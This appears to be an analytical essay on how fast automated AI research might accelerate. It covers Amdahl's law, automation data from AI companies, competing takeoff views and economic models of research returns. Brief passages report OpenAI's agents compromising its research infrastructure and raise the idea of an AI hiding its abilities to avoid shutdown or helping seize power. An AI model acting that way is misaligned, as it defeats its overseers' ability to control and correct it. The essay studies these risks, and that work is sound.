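Even in a good partnership, the slower partner limits the speed of the whole. The computer designer Gene Amdahl gave the standard calculation in 1967, for programs that can run only partly in parallel. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest does not change, then:

**speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)**

Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI makes 80 percent of the work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay the same, so the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. If the AI's part took no time, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up can never be more than fivefold. The table gives the result for other shares of the work.

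| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

An organisation that wants more speed therefore has a reason to hand people's work to AI. In the example, people's work took up 20 percent of the time in the original project but takes up 71 percent in the shortened one. Making the AI ten times faster again would raise the speed-up only from 3.6 times to 4.8 times. Giving the existing AI three-quarters of the people's work, so that it does 95 percent of the total, would raise it to 6.9 times. This incentive grows as AI improves. With AI that is 100 times faster than people, a laboratory that keeps people on 20 percent of the work is less than a third as fast as a rival that keeps them on 5 percent.

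A race between organisations of people and AI could therefore become a race between AIs that work almost alone. Bostrom's reason for expecting organisations to improve slowly would then lose its force, because fewer of the steps would happen at human speed.

The formula leaves out that a real organisation can change the mix of its work, for instance by running many more experiments when they become cheap and thinking less about each one. People also catch errors, so removing them can slow the work. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company temporarily shut down its training system and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. Kahn (2026), in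 *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, quotes his view that the difficulty is automating research in a way that "keeps people a part of the continued improvement process".

Human review of code is already under this pressure. Anthropic reports that its staff now produce so much code that reviewing it has become a bottleneck. An AI reviewer therefore checks every proposed change before it joins the codebase. When tested on old changes, the reviewer found about a third of the bugs behind past failures of Anthropic's website claude.ai, so it is useful as an extra check but not enough on its own.

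*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measures human review across 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests (proposed changes to code) that showed no sign of AI use. The typical rate for pull requests with signs of AI use was about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears if each contributor, rather than each pull request, counts equally. Among developers who operate fleets of AI agents, the rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code, even on code with no trace of AI. The heaviest users of AI have moved furthest from human review, as expected given the incentive, but they were already unusual in 2024, so AI does not explain the whole difference.

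### Automation inside the AI companies

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Code is only part of AI research and development. AI systems completed 26 percent of that work at Anthropic with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper by Chan and colleagues.

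The 80 percent figure includes code that AI writes under direction, while the 26 percent figure covers only work it does on its own. An earlier survey by Anthropic found that most of its employees used Claude constantly but could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work to it. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and left the rest unchanged, Amdahl's law implies that the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain has to come from AI helping people with the other 74 percent.

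Anthropic says that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR researcher Thomas Kwa has tried to work out what the increase implies, using a model that some of his colleagues dispute. If engineers had spent half their time on work other than coding, and every piece of code still needed the same amount of that work, even instant coding could at most double their output. An eightfold rise means that the other work was a much smaller share, that AI sped it up too, or that much of the new code needs less thought. Some evidence supports the last explanation. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, so probably nobody would have done the work without AI.

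Claude is strongest when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it run about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

Anthropic also asked a team of Claude agents to work out how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, which is an open problem in AI safety. In a week, two researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best that the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The solution did not transfer cleanly to models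 of the size Anthropic sells.

OpenAI's account is similar. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work, whereas before June its agents had worked less in total than its people. Kahn describes this as more than three days of research output for each human day, but OpenAI was counting the hours that agents ran, and an agent may produce much more or much less in an hour than a researcher does.

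OpenAI says that it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities, and very little of the agents' output is high-level planning. Over half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although the company also had much more computing power.

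These figures measure activity, and a company can be much busier without making much faster progress. Staff estimates are no better guide, because people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI, though the company believes the true figure was somewhat lower. In a 2025 trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

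*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes a later, independent estimate of Anthropic's progress by METR. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the explanation, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. If that means 80 percent of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one.

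The estimates vary widely. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and only 1.4 times when the comparison includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. Even so, these estimates are better evidence than a count of lines of code, because METR measured how fast the models improved.

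The speed-up came mostly from AI assisting researchers. According to a summary by the non-profit Globaia, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life". So Anthropic was still an AI-augmented organisation when it reached roughly double speed, as the organisational version of the scenario predicts.

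Estimates differ on how much overall progress speeds up when researchers work faster. Anthropic estimated that AI would need to help its staff roughly ten times as much as it then did to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that progress would double if each researcher worked about five times as fast. METR's later finding fits the Redwood guess better, unless AI's help to the staff grew about tenfold within a few months. Neither estimate settles whether progress will keep accelerating or run into diminishing returns.

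### Studies of other companies

Ordinary software companies provide better-documented cases, because outside researchers can compare developers before and after they adopt AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Changes in staff do not explain the increase, because the average rose slightly more among the 246 developers who were active in both periods.

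The order to double pull requests may account for part of the gain, because developers can meet it by splitting their work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues found that adopting AI explained only part of the increase, though developers who used it more gained more. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on the coding tool Claude Code rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. The company was therefore paying roughly 12 times as much for the tool per pull request, although $856 is still small compared with a developer's salary.

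AI tools may increase the amount of code developers write much more than the amount of software they finish. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied over 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete a line of code as the developer types raised coding activity by 40 percent. Adding agents that work interactively brought the total gain to 140 percent, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180 percent. But the number of projects rose by only 50 percent, and releases by 30 percent.

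Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks between writing code and releasing a product. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. When AI effort becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to human effort, producers raise the ratio of AI to human effort by only about 0.25 percent, because the two work best together. As an illustration, if AI and people start with equal weight in the standard economic formula and human effort stays fixed, even unlimited AI effort would raise output by only about 26 percent. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

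An AI company avoids some of these bottlenecks. It can benefit from a faster training method without needing customers first, and it can use a new model internally before its rivals can buy it. The developers in both studies mostly used tools that anyone could buy, so their gains gave no single company a lead.

AI companies can also use AI much more heavily than their customers do. By August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using over $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. With 21 working days in a month, the median comes to about $12,600 a month, almost 15 times what He and colleagues' company was spending per developer on Claude Code four months earlier. The gap between the median and the top tenth suggests that most OpenAI researchers could still use far more, if the company has the chips to spare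 and there is useful work for the extra agents.

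## The case for a gradual transition shared by many actors

The software developers who sped up their work with AI mostly used tools that their competitors could buy too. People who expect a gradual transition think AI will keep spreading in this way, so that many organisations advance together and none gets far ahead. They disagree about much else. Hanson thinks growth could become extremely fast, while Christiano expects several years of obvious warning. The engineer Eric Drexler focuses more on the structure of AI systems than on their speed. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the main effects of AI to take decades.

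### Hanson: many small innovations

In the 2008 debate, Hanson argued from economics that growth comes from an enormous number of small improvements, which people make in many places and then sell or copy. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the later course of the debate, illustrates this with the Industrial Revolution. Mechanical gears led to the steam engine, which led to the railway. The world changed over a few decades, but there was no single moment when industrialisation happened.

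Hanson thought that minds work in a similar way, with most of a capable mind's ability coming from a large store of knowledge and specialised skills, and much less from a few deep insights about how to think. A project with a better basic design would still need all of that knowledge and those skills, and the cheapest way to get them would be to trade with the people who already had them.

Hanson made the point with an imaginary company called UberTool. Its founders tell investors that they have found a set of tools that can improve one another. They plan to work in isolation and emerge with enough technology to take over much of the economy. Hanson thought an investor should doubt this plan, because an isolated company has to produce for itself every improvement that its competitors can buy from one another. If UberTool started with a thousandth of the world's inventive work and became ten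 times more productive, it would do about 1 percent of the total. To match everyone else combined, it would have to become about a thousand times more productive while the rest of the world made no progress.

Hanson's forecast is gradual only in that no single project gets far ahead of the others. He estimates that the human economy doubled about every 200,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Another jump of similar size would shorten the doubling time to between a week and a month. He expected this jump to come from emulations of scanned human brains, which now look much further off than other kinds of AI, but his argument about trade doesn't depend on them.

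The main reply to Hanson is that a company can trade without sharing its most important product. An AI company can buy chips, electricity and data from the rest of the economy while keeping its best model for its own research. It then benefits from other people's innovations without sharing the one that matters most, so its task is far easier than UberTool's. A weaker form of Hanson's argument still holds, because a company that holds back a model gives up the revenue from selling it, and it may need that revenue to pay for its chips. It could more easily afford to do this for a few months than for ten years.

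### Christiano: weaker versions come first

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano argues that if a company can build a transformative AI, someone could probably have built a slightly worse one a little earlier. That weaker system would also have been very valuable, so companies will build it and use it. By the time anyone has a vastly superhuman AI, less capable systems should already have changed the economy and the balance of military power. The leader would then be competing against rivals who also have very good AI, rather than against the world as it was in 2018.

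He proposed a test for this kind of slow takeoff:

**World output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles.**

Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year doubling. Such a takeoff is "slow" only in the sense that people would see the acceleration coming. World output now grows roughly 2.8 percent a year and doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of 19 percent a year, far above any rate in the history of the world economy. If successive doublings took eight, four, two and one years, output would grow sixteenfold in fifteen years, which would take a century at today's pace.

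These few years matter because people could study AI systems slightly below the human level, and governments could react before the most dangerous systems existed. However, no single actor would be in charge. Apart from a few very large actors, such as the American and Chinese governments and perhaps the biggest companies, everybody would be subject to the usual political and economic competition. Christiano is not certain of this outcome, and put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

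Much of the support for his view comes from the history of technology. Ships, computers and chess programs mostly improved fairly smoothly. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a sudden jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. It reports that large jumps are extremely rare across all technologies and finds no convincing argument that AI is more prone to them, though it treats the question as open.

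Yudkowsky's best-known counterexample to gradual progress is the jump in ability from chimpanzees to humans. Humans and chimpanzees split from a common ancestor about seven million years ago, out of some 500 million years of animal evolution. The same fraction of the time since AI research began in 1955 is about a year. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or engineering, so small changes could bring large gains in both. He argues that AI companies should find such easy gains early because they are trying to make their systems useful. Yudkowsky agrees that this makes a difference, but still thinks some small change in design could suddenly make an AI capable in many fields at once.

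The more damaging reply is that output can lag behind what AI is able to do, because new technology raises output only after people are allowed to use it and have put it to work. Yudkowsky has suggested that AI could wipe out humanity while self-driving cars are still waiting for government approval. An AI might also hide its abilities if it expected its operators to shut it down, or a laboratory could use its best systems only for its own research. In each case, weaker versions would exist, as Christiano predicts, but they would barely show up in economic statistics.

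The test also becomes harder to pass as superhuman AI gets closer. If the first one-year doubling began in January 2031, the four-year doubling would have to begin by January 2027, and world growth would have to jump almost immediately to an average of 19 percent a year. Events inside AI companies fit Christiano's reasoning better than the economic statistics do. He predicted that AI would be mediocre at improving AI before it was great at it. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed, mostly because AI was assisting its researchers, which resembles this mediocre stage.

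The future Hanson describes could also count as a fast takeoff under Christiano's definition, even if thousands of firms shared the gains. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. An economy that went from doubling every 15 years to doubling every month might never have that four-year doubling.

### Drexler: many services and no single agent

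Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* proposes a model called *comprehensive AI services*, in which each AI system performs a limited task, such as translating a document, designing a circuit or testing a program. Drexler started from how engineers develop software, with different people and programs doing different parts of the work. He disagreed with Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who had mostly imagined one AI that has its own goals and rewrites itself.

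Some of these services help develop others. One might propose a new network design, a second write the training code, a third run the experiments, and a fourth look for errors in the results. People would choose which products to build. Better services would speed up the next round of research. This would be recursive self-improvement, but no system would modify itself or have plans of its own. Together, the services could eventually do anything a superintelligent agent could, including developing new services on demand.

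This model doesn't require progress to be slow. Its main safety advantage is that people can limit what each system knows, how long it runs and which resources it can use. They can also have independently built systems check one another's work. A self-improving agent that appeared in such a world would have no obvious way to gain a sudden lead, because people would already have services of similar ability.

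Critics reply that people will want agents anyway. A customer who needs a working product would rather give the whole job to one system than coordinate twenty services. A system that can decide which experiment to run next, or which information to look up, also has an advantage over one that waits for instructions. Companies now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks. A single general model can translate, write code and design experiments, so AI has become less specialised than Drexler's examples suggest.

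Companies use these models in a way that is closer to Drexler's picture. OpenAI's research agents, for instance, are many separate copies that work on tasks people have assigned. Drexler was right that a laboratory could automate much of its research without building one unified agent. But we can infer little from this about how many laboratories will be in the lead, since one company could own every service used in the research. His argument is therefore much stronger against the scenario in which an AI takes over by itself than against the one in which an organisation of people and AI pulls ahead.

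### Narayanan and Kapoor: the limits set by adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even very rapid progress in the laboratory would change the world slowly, a view they restated later that year. They compare AI to electricity and the Industrial Revolution, and call it "normal" because they expect it to affect society through the same steps as other powerful technologies.

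They distinguish between three things that forecasts often run together:

- *Methods* are the underlying techniques and models, which can improve very quickly.
- *Applications* are products that turn a model's abilities into something people can use, such as a coding agent.
- *Adoption* is the process by which people and organisations learn to use these products and change how they work.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) further divide adoption into the time individuals need to learn and the time institutions need to change their structures, rules and laws. They expect institutional change to be slowest. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks are obvious.

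Their main historical example is the electric factory. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove all its machines through belts and gears. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric one and gained little. The large gains came after they realised they could deliver power wherever they needed it and rearrange the factory around the flow of production. This took about 40 years, because it also required new ways of training and hiring workers, and new labour laws.

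Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that this reorganisation has barely begun for AI, even in software engineering. He divides a software engineer's job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone can answer for. Coding agents speed up writing the code, which he estimates was only about a third of the work. By Amdahl's law, even instant coding would make the whole job only 1.5 times as fast. Reliability is another obstacle. Narayanan's team tested models released by three leading companies over about two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that succeeds on 70 percent of tasks is useful if a business knows which tasks those are, but much less useful if the business can't predict where it will fail.

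Recursive self-improvement would not remove these limits, they argue, because most of them lie outside the AI. Medical treatments need clinical trials, which can involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. Other tasks, such as predicting the exact weather a year ahead, have limits that more intelligence cannot overcome. Narayanan therefore rejects the idea that the first country to reach an AI milestone will collect most of the economic reward. Kapoor and Narayanan add in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that rival states can match the most advanced systems within months, because the core techniques are widely known and AI has no equivalent of the enriched uranium used in nuclear weapons.

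Narayanan and Kapoor disagree sharply with Christiano about growth. They expect AI to bring year-on-year improvement like that from electricity and the internet, so neither of the doublings in his test would occur as far ahead as they think anyone can foresee. Their view also depends less than his on AI progressing smoothly. They argue that a new breakthrough would be no reason to doubt it, because they never claimed that AI would stop improving.

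In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor set out what would count against their view in a joint statement with three of the people behind AI 2027, a scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a few years. The statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as the best people, and do nearly everything faster and more cheaply. Both groups agree that AI will be a normal technology until it gets close to that point, and that the result would not be normal at all if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect this, because they think such a system would have to learn from long experience outside the laboratory.

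Their position on self-improvement has moved a little. In 2025 they said AI researchers were nowhere close to achieving it, and that if anyone did, their own thesis as a whole was more likely to be wrong. In July 2026 Narayanan told an audience of researchers that it was achievable in the laboratory but would not quickly put people out of work. Their case therefore now depends more on the barriers to adoption.

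The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the group behind AI 2027, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on cautious adopters such as hospitals and courts, when the most aggressive users set the pace. It considers AI companies the most important of these users, followed by governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation of their internal research, have staff who are unusually good at using AI, and can put new models to work at once. The reply also argues that rapid exponential growth can be dangerous without sudden jumps, just as the face of Mount Everest is dangerous to ski even though its slope is continuous.

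The two sides read even the existing evidence differently. AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The surveys presumably asked about different uses, and neither shows how often AI changed a decision. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of users chose one on any given day.

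The figures for doctors matter for forecasts of economic growth, but they have little bearing on whether one organisation could get far ahead. Getting far ahead requires the leader's own staff to adopt AI, and at Anthropic and OpenAI they already have. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can misuse AI to cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Similarly, a company or state that wanted to use AI to seize power might not need to wait for hospitals and schools to reorganise, though it would still need weapons, factories or influence over people, some of which take a long time to acquire.

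### What the views predict

The table compares the single-leader view with the gradual ones, and names the gradual views separately where they differ.

| | Single leader | Gradual and shared |
|---|---|---|
| Warning time | Hours to weeks if an AI works alone, perhaps months if an organisation leads | Several years for Christiano, decades for Narayanan and Kapoor |
| World output before superhuman AI | Grows at close to its usual rate | Doubles within four years for Christiano; grows steadily, as with earlier technologies, for Narayanan and Kapoor |
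| Number of leading actors | One | A few governments and large companies for Christiano, many trading firms for Hanson |
| Where inventions appear | Inside the leading project, which can keep them secret | Across the economy, as firms sell, copy and adapt them |
| Role of states | Little time to act, unless a state owns or seizes the leading project | Time to regulate, negotiate and develop their own AI |

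Drexler's view has no column because he predicts little about most of these questions. The AI services he describes could develop quickly or slowly, and in one company or many. He does predict that recursive improvement will involve many systems with limited tasks.

Economic growth is a poor guide to which view is right, at least early on. Ordinary growth is consistent with both Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast and a fast takeoff that has not yet begun. A jump to 10 or 15 percent growth would be strong evidence for Christiano's view and against the other two. Whether AI companies release their inventions or keep them internal may be more informative. If their best systems reach customers within weeks and competitors soon match them, that would support the gradual views. If companies withhold more and more of their best work while their own research speeds up, the single-leader view becomes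 more plausible, even if the rest of the economy looks normal. Partly for this reason, both groups behind the joint statement call a secret intelligence explosion dangerous and ask companies to publish more about what their systems can do.

### Gradual disempowerment

A gradual transition could still end badly. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe how people could lose control of their future without a sudden takeover, a singleton, or an AI that plots against anyone. They start from the fact that economies, states and cultures have so far depended on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This dependence gives ordinary people influence, because they can stop working, buying, obeying or fighting.

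By doing people's jobs more cheaply, AI could weaken their influence over companies, governments and culture. A company that replaces its staff no longer has to worry that they will leave. A government that collects most of its revenue from automated companies, and has automated police, has less reason to fear a strike or a revolt. Countries that live on oil revenue offer a partial precedent, since governments that don't need their citizens' taxes have often been less responsive to their wishes. AI systems could also come to produce most of the news, entertainment and companionship, and the ideas that spread best might do people little good.

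Kulveit and colleagues think it would also become harder to use one institution to correct another, for instance by electing a government that regulates AI companies, because the institutions influence each other. Wealthy automated companies could lobby the government, the government could shape the media, and the media could persuade voters that nothing needed to change. Each step might look reasonable to the person taking it. A manager who kept people in jobs that AI did better would lose business to competitors who did not, and so would a laboratory that insisted on human review of every change to its code.

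One objection is that people would still have influence because they would own the companies and have legal rights. Democracies also already look after many people who do not work. Pensioners, for example, keep their incomes partly because they vote. The reply is that rights and votes depend on people being willing and able to enforce them, and in the past enforcement has always involved a large number of people. Nobody knows whether the law alone could protect people who had lost all their economic and military importance, because no society has tried it.

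Narayanan says people don't have to let this happen. He calls a future in which AI owns and runs companies "already dystopian", whether or not the AI shares human values, and says governments should prevent it. The slower pace he expects would give them time to do so. But it would also spread the change over thousands of separate decisions, with no single event alarming enough to make voters or governments act.

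## Would automated AI research speed up or run into diminishing returns?

Bostrom and Thorstad disagree about whether automation would speed up research enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of its problems. Economists and AI researchers have since tried to measure that difficulty from records of how much effort past improvements took. They mostly model a company with a fixed supply of chips, to find out whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating. A company that also bought more chips, or designed better ones, would progress faster than these models suggest.

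### More researchers, harder problems

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the problem using an imaginary company that has fully automated its research. The company starts with one AI, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the AI's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs.

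Suppose a company starts with one AI researcher, each AI writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of the workforce takes two papers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Progress slows even though the company has more researchers each time. If the number of papers rises by only half each time (2, 3, 4.5), the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over one month. If this continued for ever, all the doublings together would take eight months, and the model would give infinite progress at that point. The pace stays the same if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, because the workforce also doubles.

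The general version needs one number for each of the two effects. Let *A* be the level of software, where a doubling of *A* means that the same chips can do twice as much research, and let *E* be research effort. Economists commonly assume that:

**growth rate of A = c × E^λ ÷ A^β**

Here *c* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling their number doubles the pace; if it is lower, some of their work overlaps. Each doubling of software divides the pace by 2^β, so the exponent β (beta) measures how quickly good ideas run out.

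While people do the research, a company needs more and more researchers to keep progress steady. The pace stays constant when the gain from extra effort cancels the loss from harder problems, that is, when λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of software. Software then doubles λ/β times whenever effort doubles. This ratio is the *return to research effort*, or r. Dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of effort over a steady period gives an estimate of r.

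After full automation, effort grows with software, because each doubling of *A* gives the company twice as much AI labour on the same chips. Replacing *E* with *A* (and adjusting the constant) gives:

**growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)**

Progress therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β (r above 1) and slows if λ is smaller (r below 1). Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. In terms of r, this factor is 2^(λ(1/r − 1)), which simplifies to 2^(1/r − 1) if researchers lose nothing by working in parallel. The table gives the factor for that case and for one in which doubling the workforce raises the pace by only 23 percent.

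| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last (λ = 1) | The same with λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 1.09 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.05 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 3.0 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

r determines whether progress speeds up, while λ affects how sharply it does so. Progress can start fast even if r is below 1. For example, if r is 0.8, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a month, software becomes more than 100 times better in the first year and about eight times better in the second. But r cannot stay above 1 for ever, because even the best software can only get so much out of a fixed set of chips.

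### Estimates of the return to research

Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They compared how quickly algorithms in each field had become more efficient with how quickly the number of people publishing papers had grown. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 percent intervals are wide, at roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last lies entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill think the data and assumptions in this debate are shakier than most people realise.

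Chan and colleagues calculated how fast progress would become if such values held after full automation. They averaged the central estimates across the three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40, a β of 1.01 and an r of about 1.4. Each doubling would then take 76 percent as long as the one before. They assumed the first would take 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency. Nine doublings would take about 17 months, and by the end progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

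The figure of 17 months depends heavily on λ. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas most economic models assume that it no more than doubles the pace. If r stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about two years with a λ of 1 and about three years with a λ of 0.6.

The calculation is also conservative because it starts from today's pace and leaves out any jump when AI first takes over the research, which could be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers if expert-level AI needed no more computing power to run than today's systems. They put the uncertainty at a factor of ten in either direction, but even two million would be far more than the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ.

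A more basic problem is that past researchers had more and more computing power, so some of the progress that the estimates credit to their ideas may have come from the chips. The transformer, for instance, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in small runs, so it would have looked much less impressive to researchers whose hardware had stopped growing. This makes the historical r too high for a company with a fixed supply of chips. The number of published authors is also a rough measure of effort, since it can miss people in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped.

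Other omissions have the opposite effect. Most estimates count improvements in the main training run but ignore later ones, such as those from fine-tuning or better tools. They also treat a more capable AI as equivalent to some number of extra copies, although a brilliant researcher may be able to do work that no number of mediocre ones could.

Evidence from other kinds of software is mixed. Eth and Davidson report central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (an optimisation method) and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. Their best guess for AI software is between 1 and 4.

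Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden made a more cautious estimate for Forethought in August 2025. They began with a figure for image recognition from the research group Epoch AI and adjusted it in steps:

| Adjustment | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's figure for the efficiency of training | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Further improvements after the main training run | 4 |
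| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to design for | 1.7 |
| Ideas become harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

The estimate of r is sensitive to every step. For example, Davidson and Houlden doubled it to allow for more capable AI, as a compromise between a factor of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. If they had used 1.7 and made the later adjustments in the same proportions, their final estimate would have been almost exactly 1. The evidence therefore makes an r above 1 plausible but is far from establishing it.

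### How fast the first year might be

Davidson and Houlden then simulated what would happen after full automation, drawing the uncertain quantities at random from ranges they considered reasonable. The simulation has three main inputs:

- **The initial speed-up.** Software progress becomes 2 to 32 times as fast when AI takes over the research, with a median of 8.
- **The return to research.** At the start, r lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
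- **The distance to the limits of software.** AI could improve by the equivalent of 6 to 16 years of recent progress before its software could get no better.

To estimate the initial speed-up, they imagined replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. This multiplies the labour by 900 but leaves the computing power for experiments unchanged. Most of their methods, including a survey of five researchers and a simple economic model, gave speed-ups of 10 to 28 times. They chose a lower median partly because weaker AI would already have made many of the easiest improvements.

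Davidson and Houlden are least confident in their estimate of how far software efficiency can rise before it reaches its limits. They guessed that training the first AI able to do all the research would take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up. They then added possible improvements on the brain itself, such as more relevant study material and direct communication between copies. They expect efficiency to rise by at least several factors of ten, but Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whose work they cite, doubt that a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold gain.

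The simulation gave about a 60 percent chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten. For the same progress within four months, the chances were about 40 and 10 percent. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and the first version of ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden attribute only half of recent AI progress to software, so if chips stopped improving, three years of overall progress in one year would require six years' worth of software progress.

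In a typical run, most of the speed comes from the initial jump. With every input at its median, software progress starts at eight times its old pace, rises to only about ten times, and then slows as r falls below 1. So someone who accepts a large initial jump could expect several years of progress in the first year even if they doubt that r is above 1. Chan and colleagues' scenario has no initial jump and relies entirely on later acceleration.

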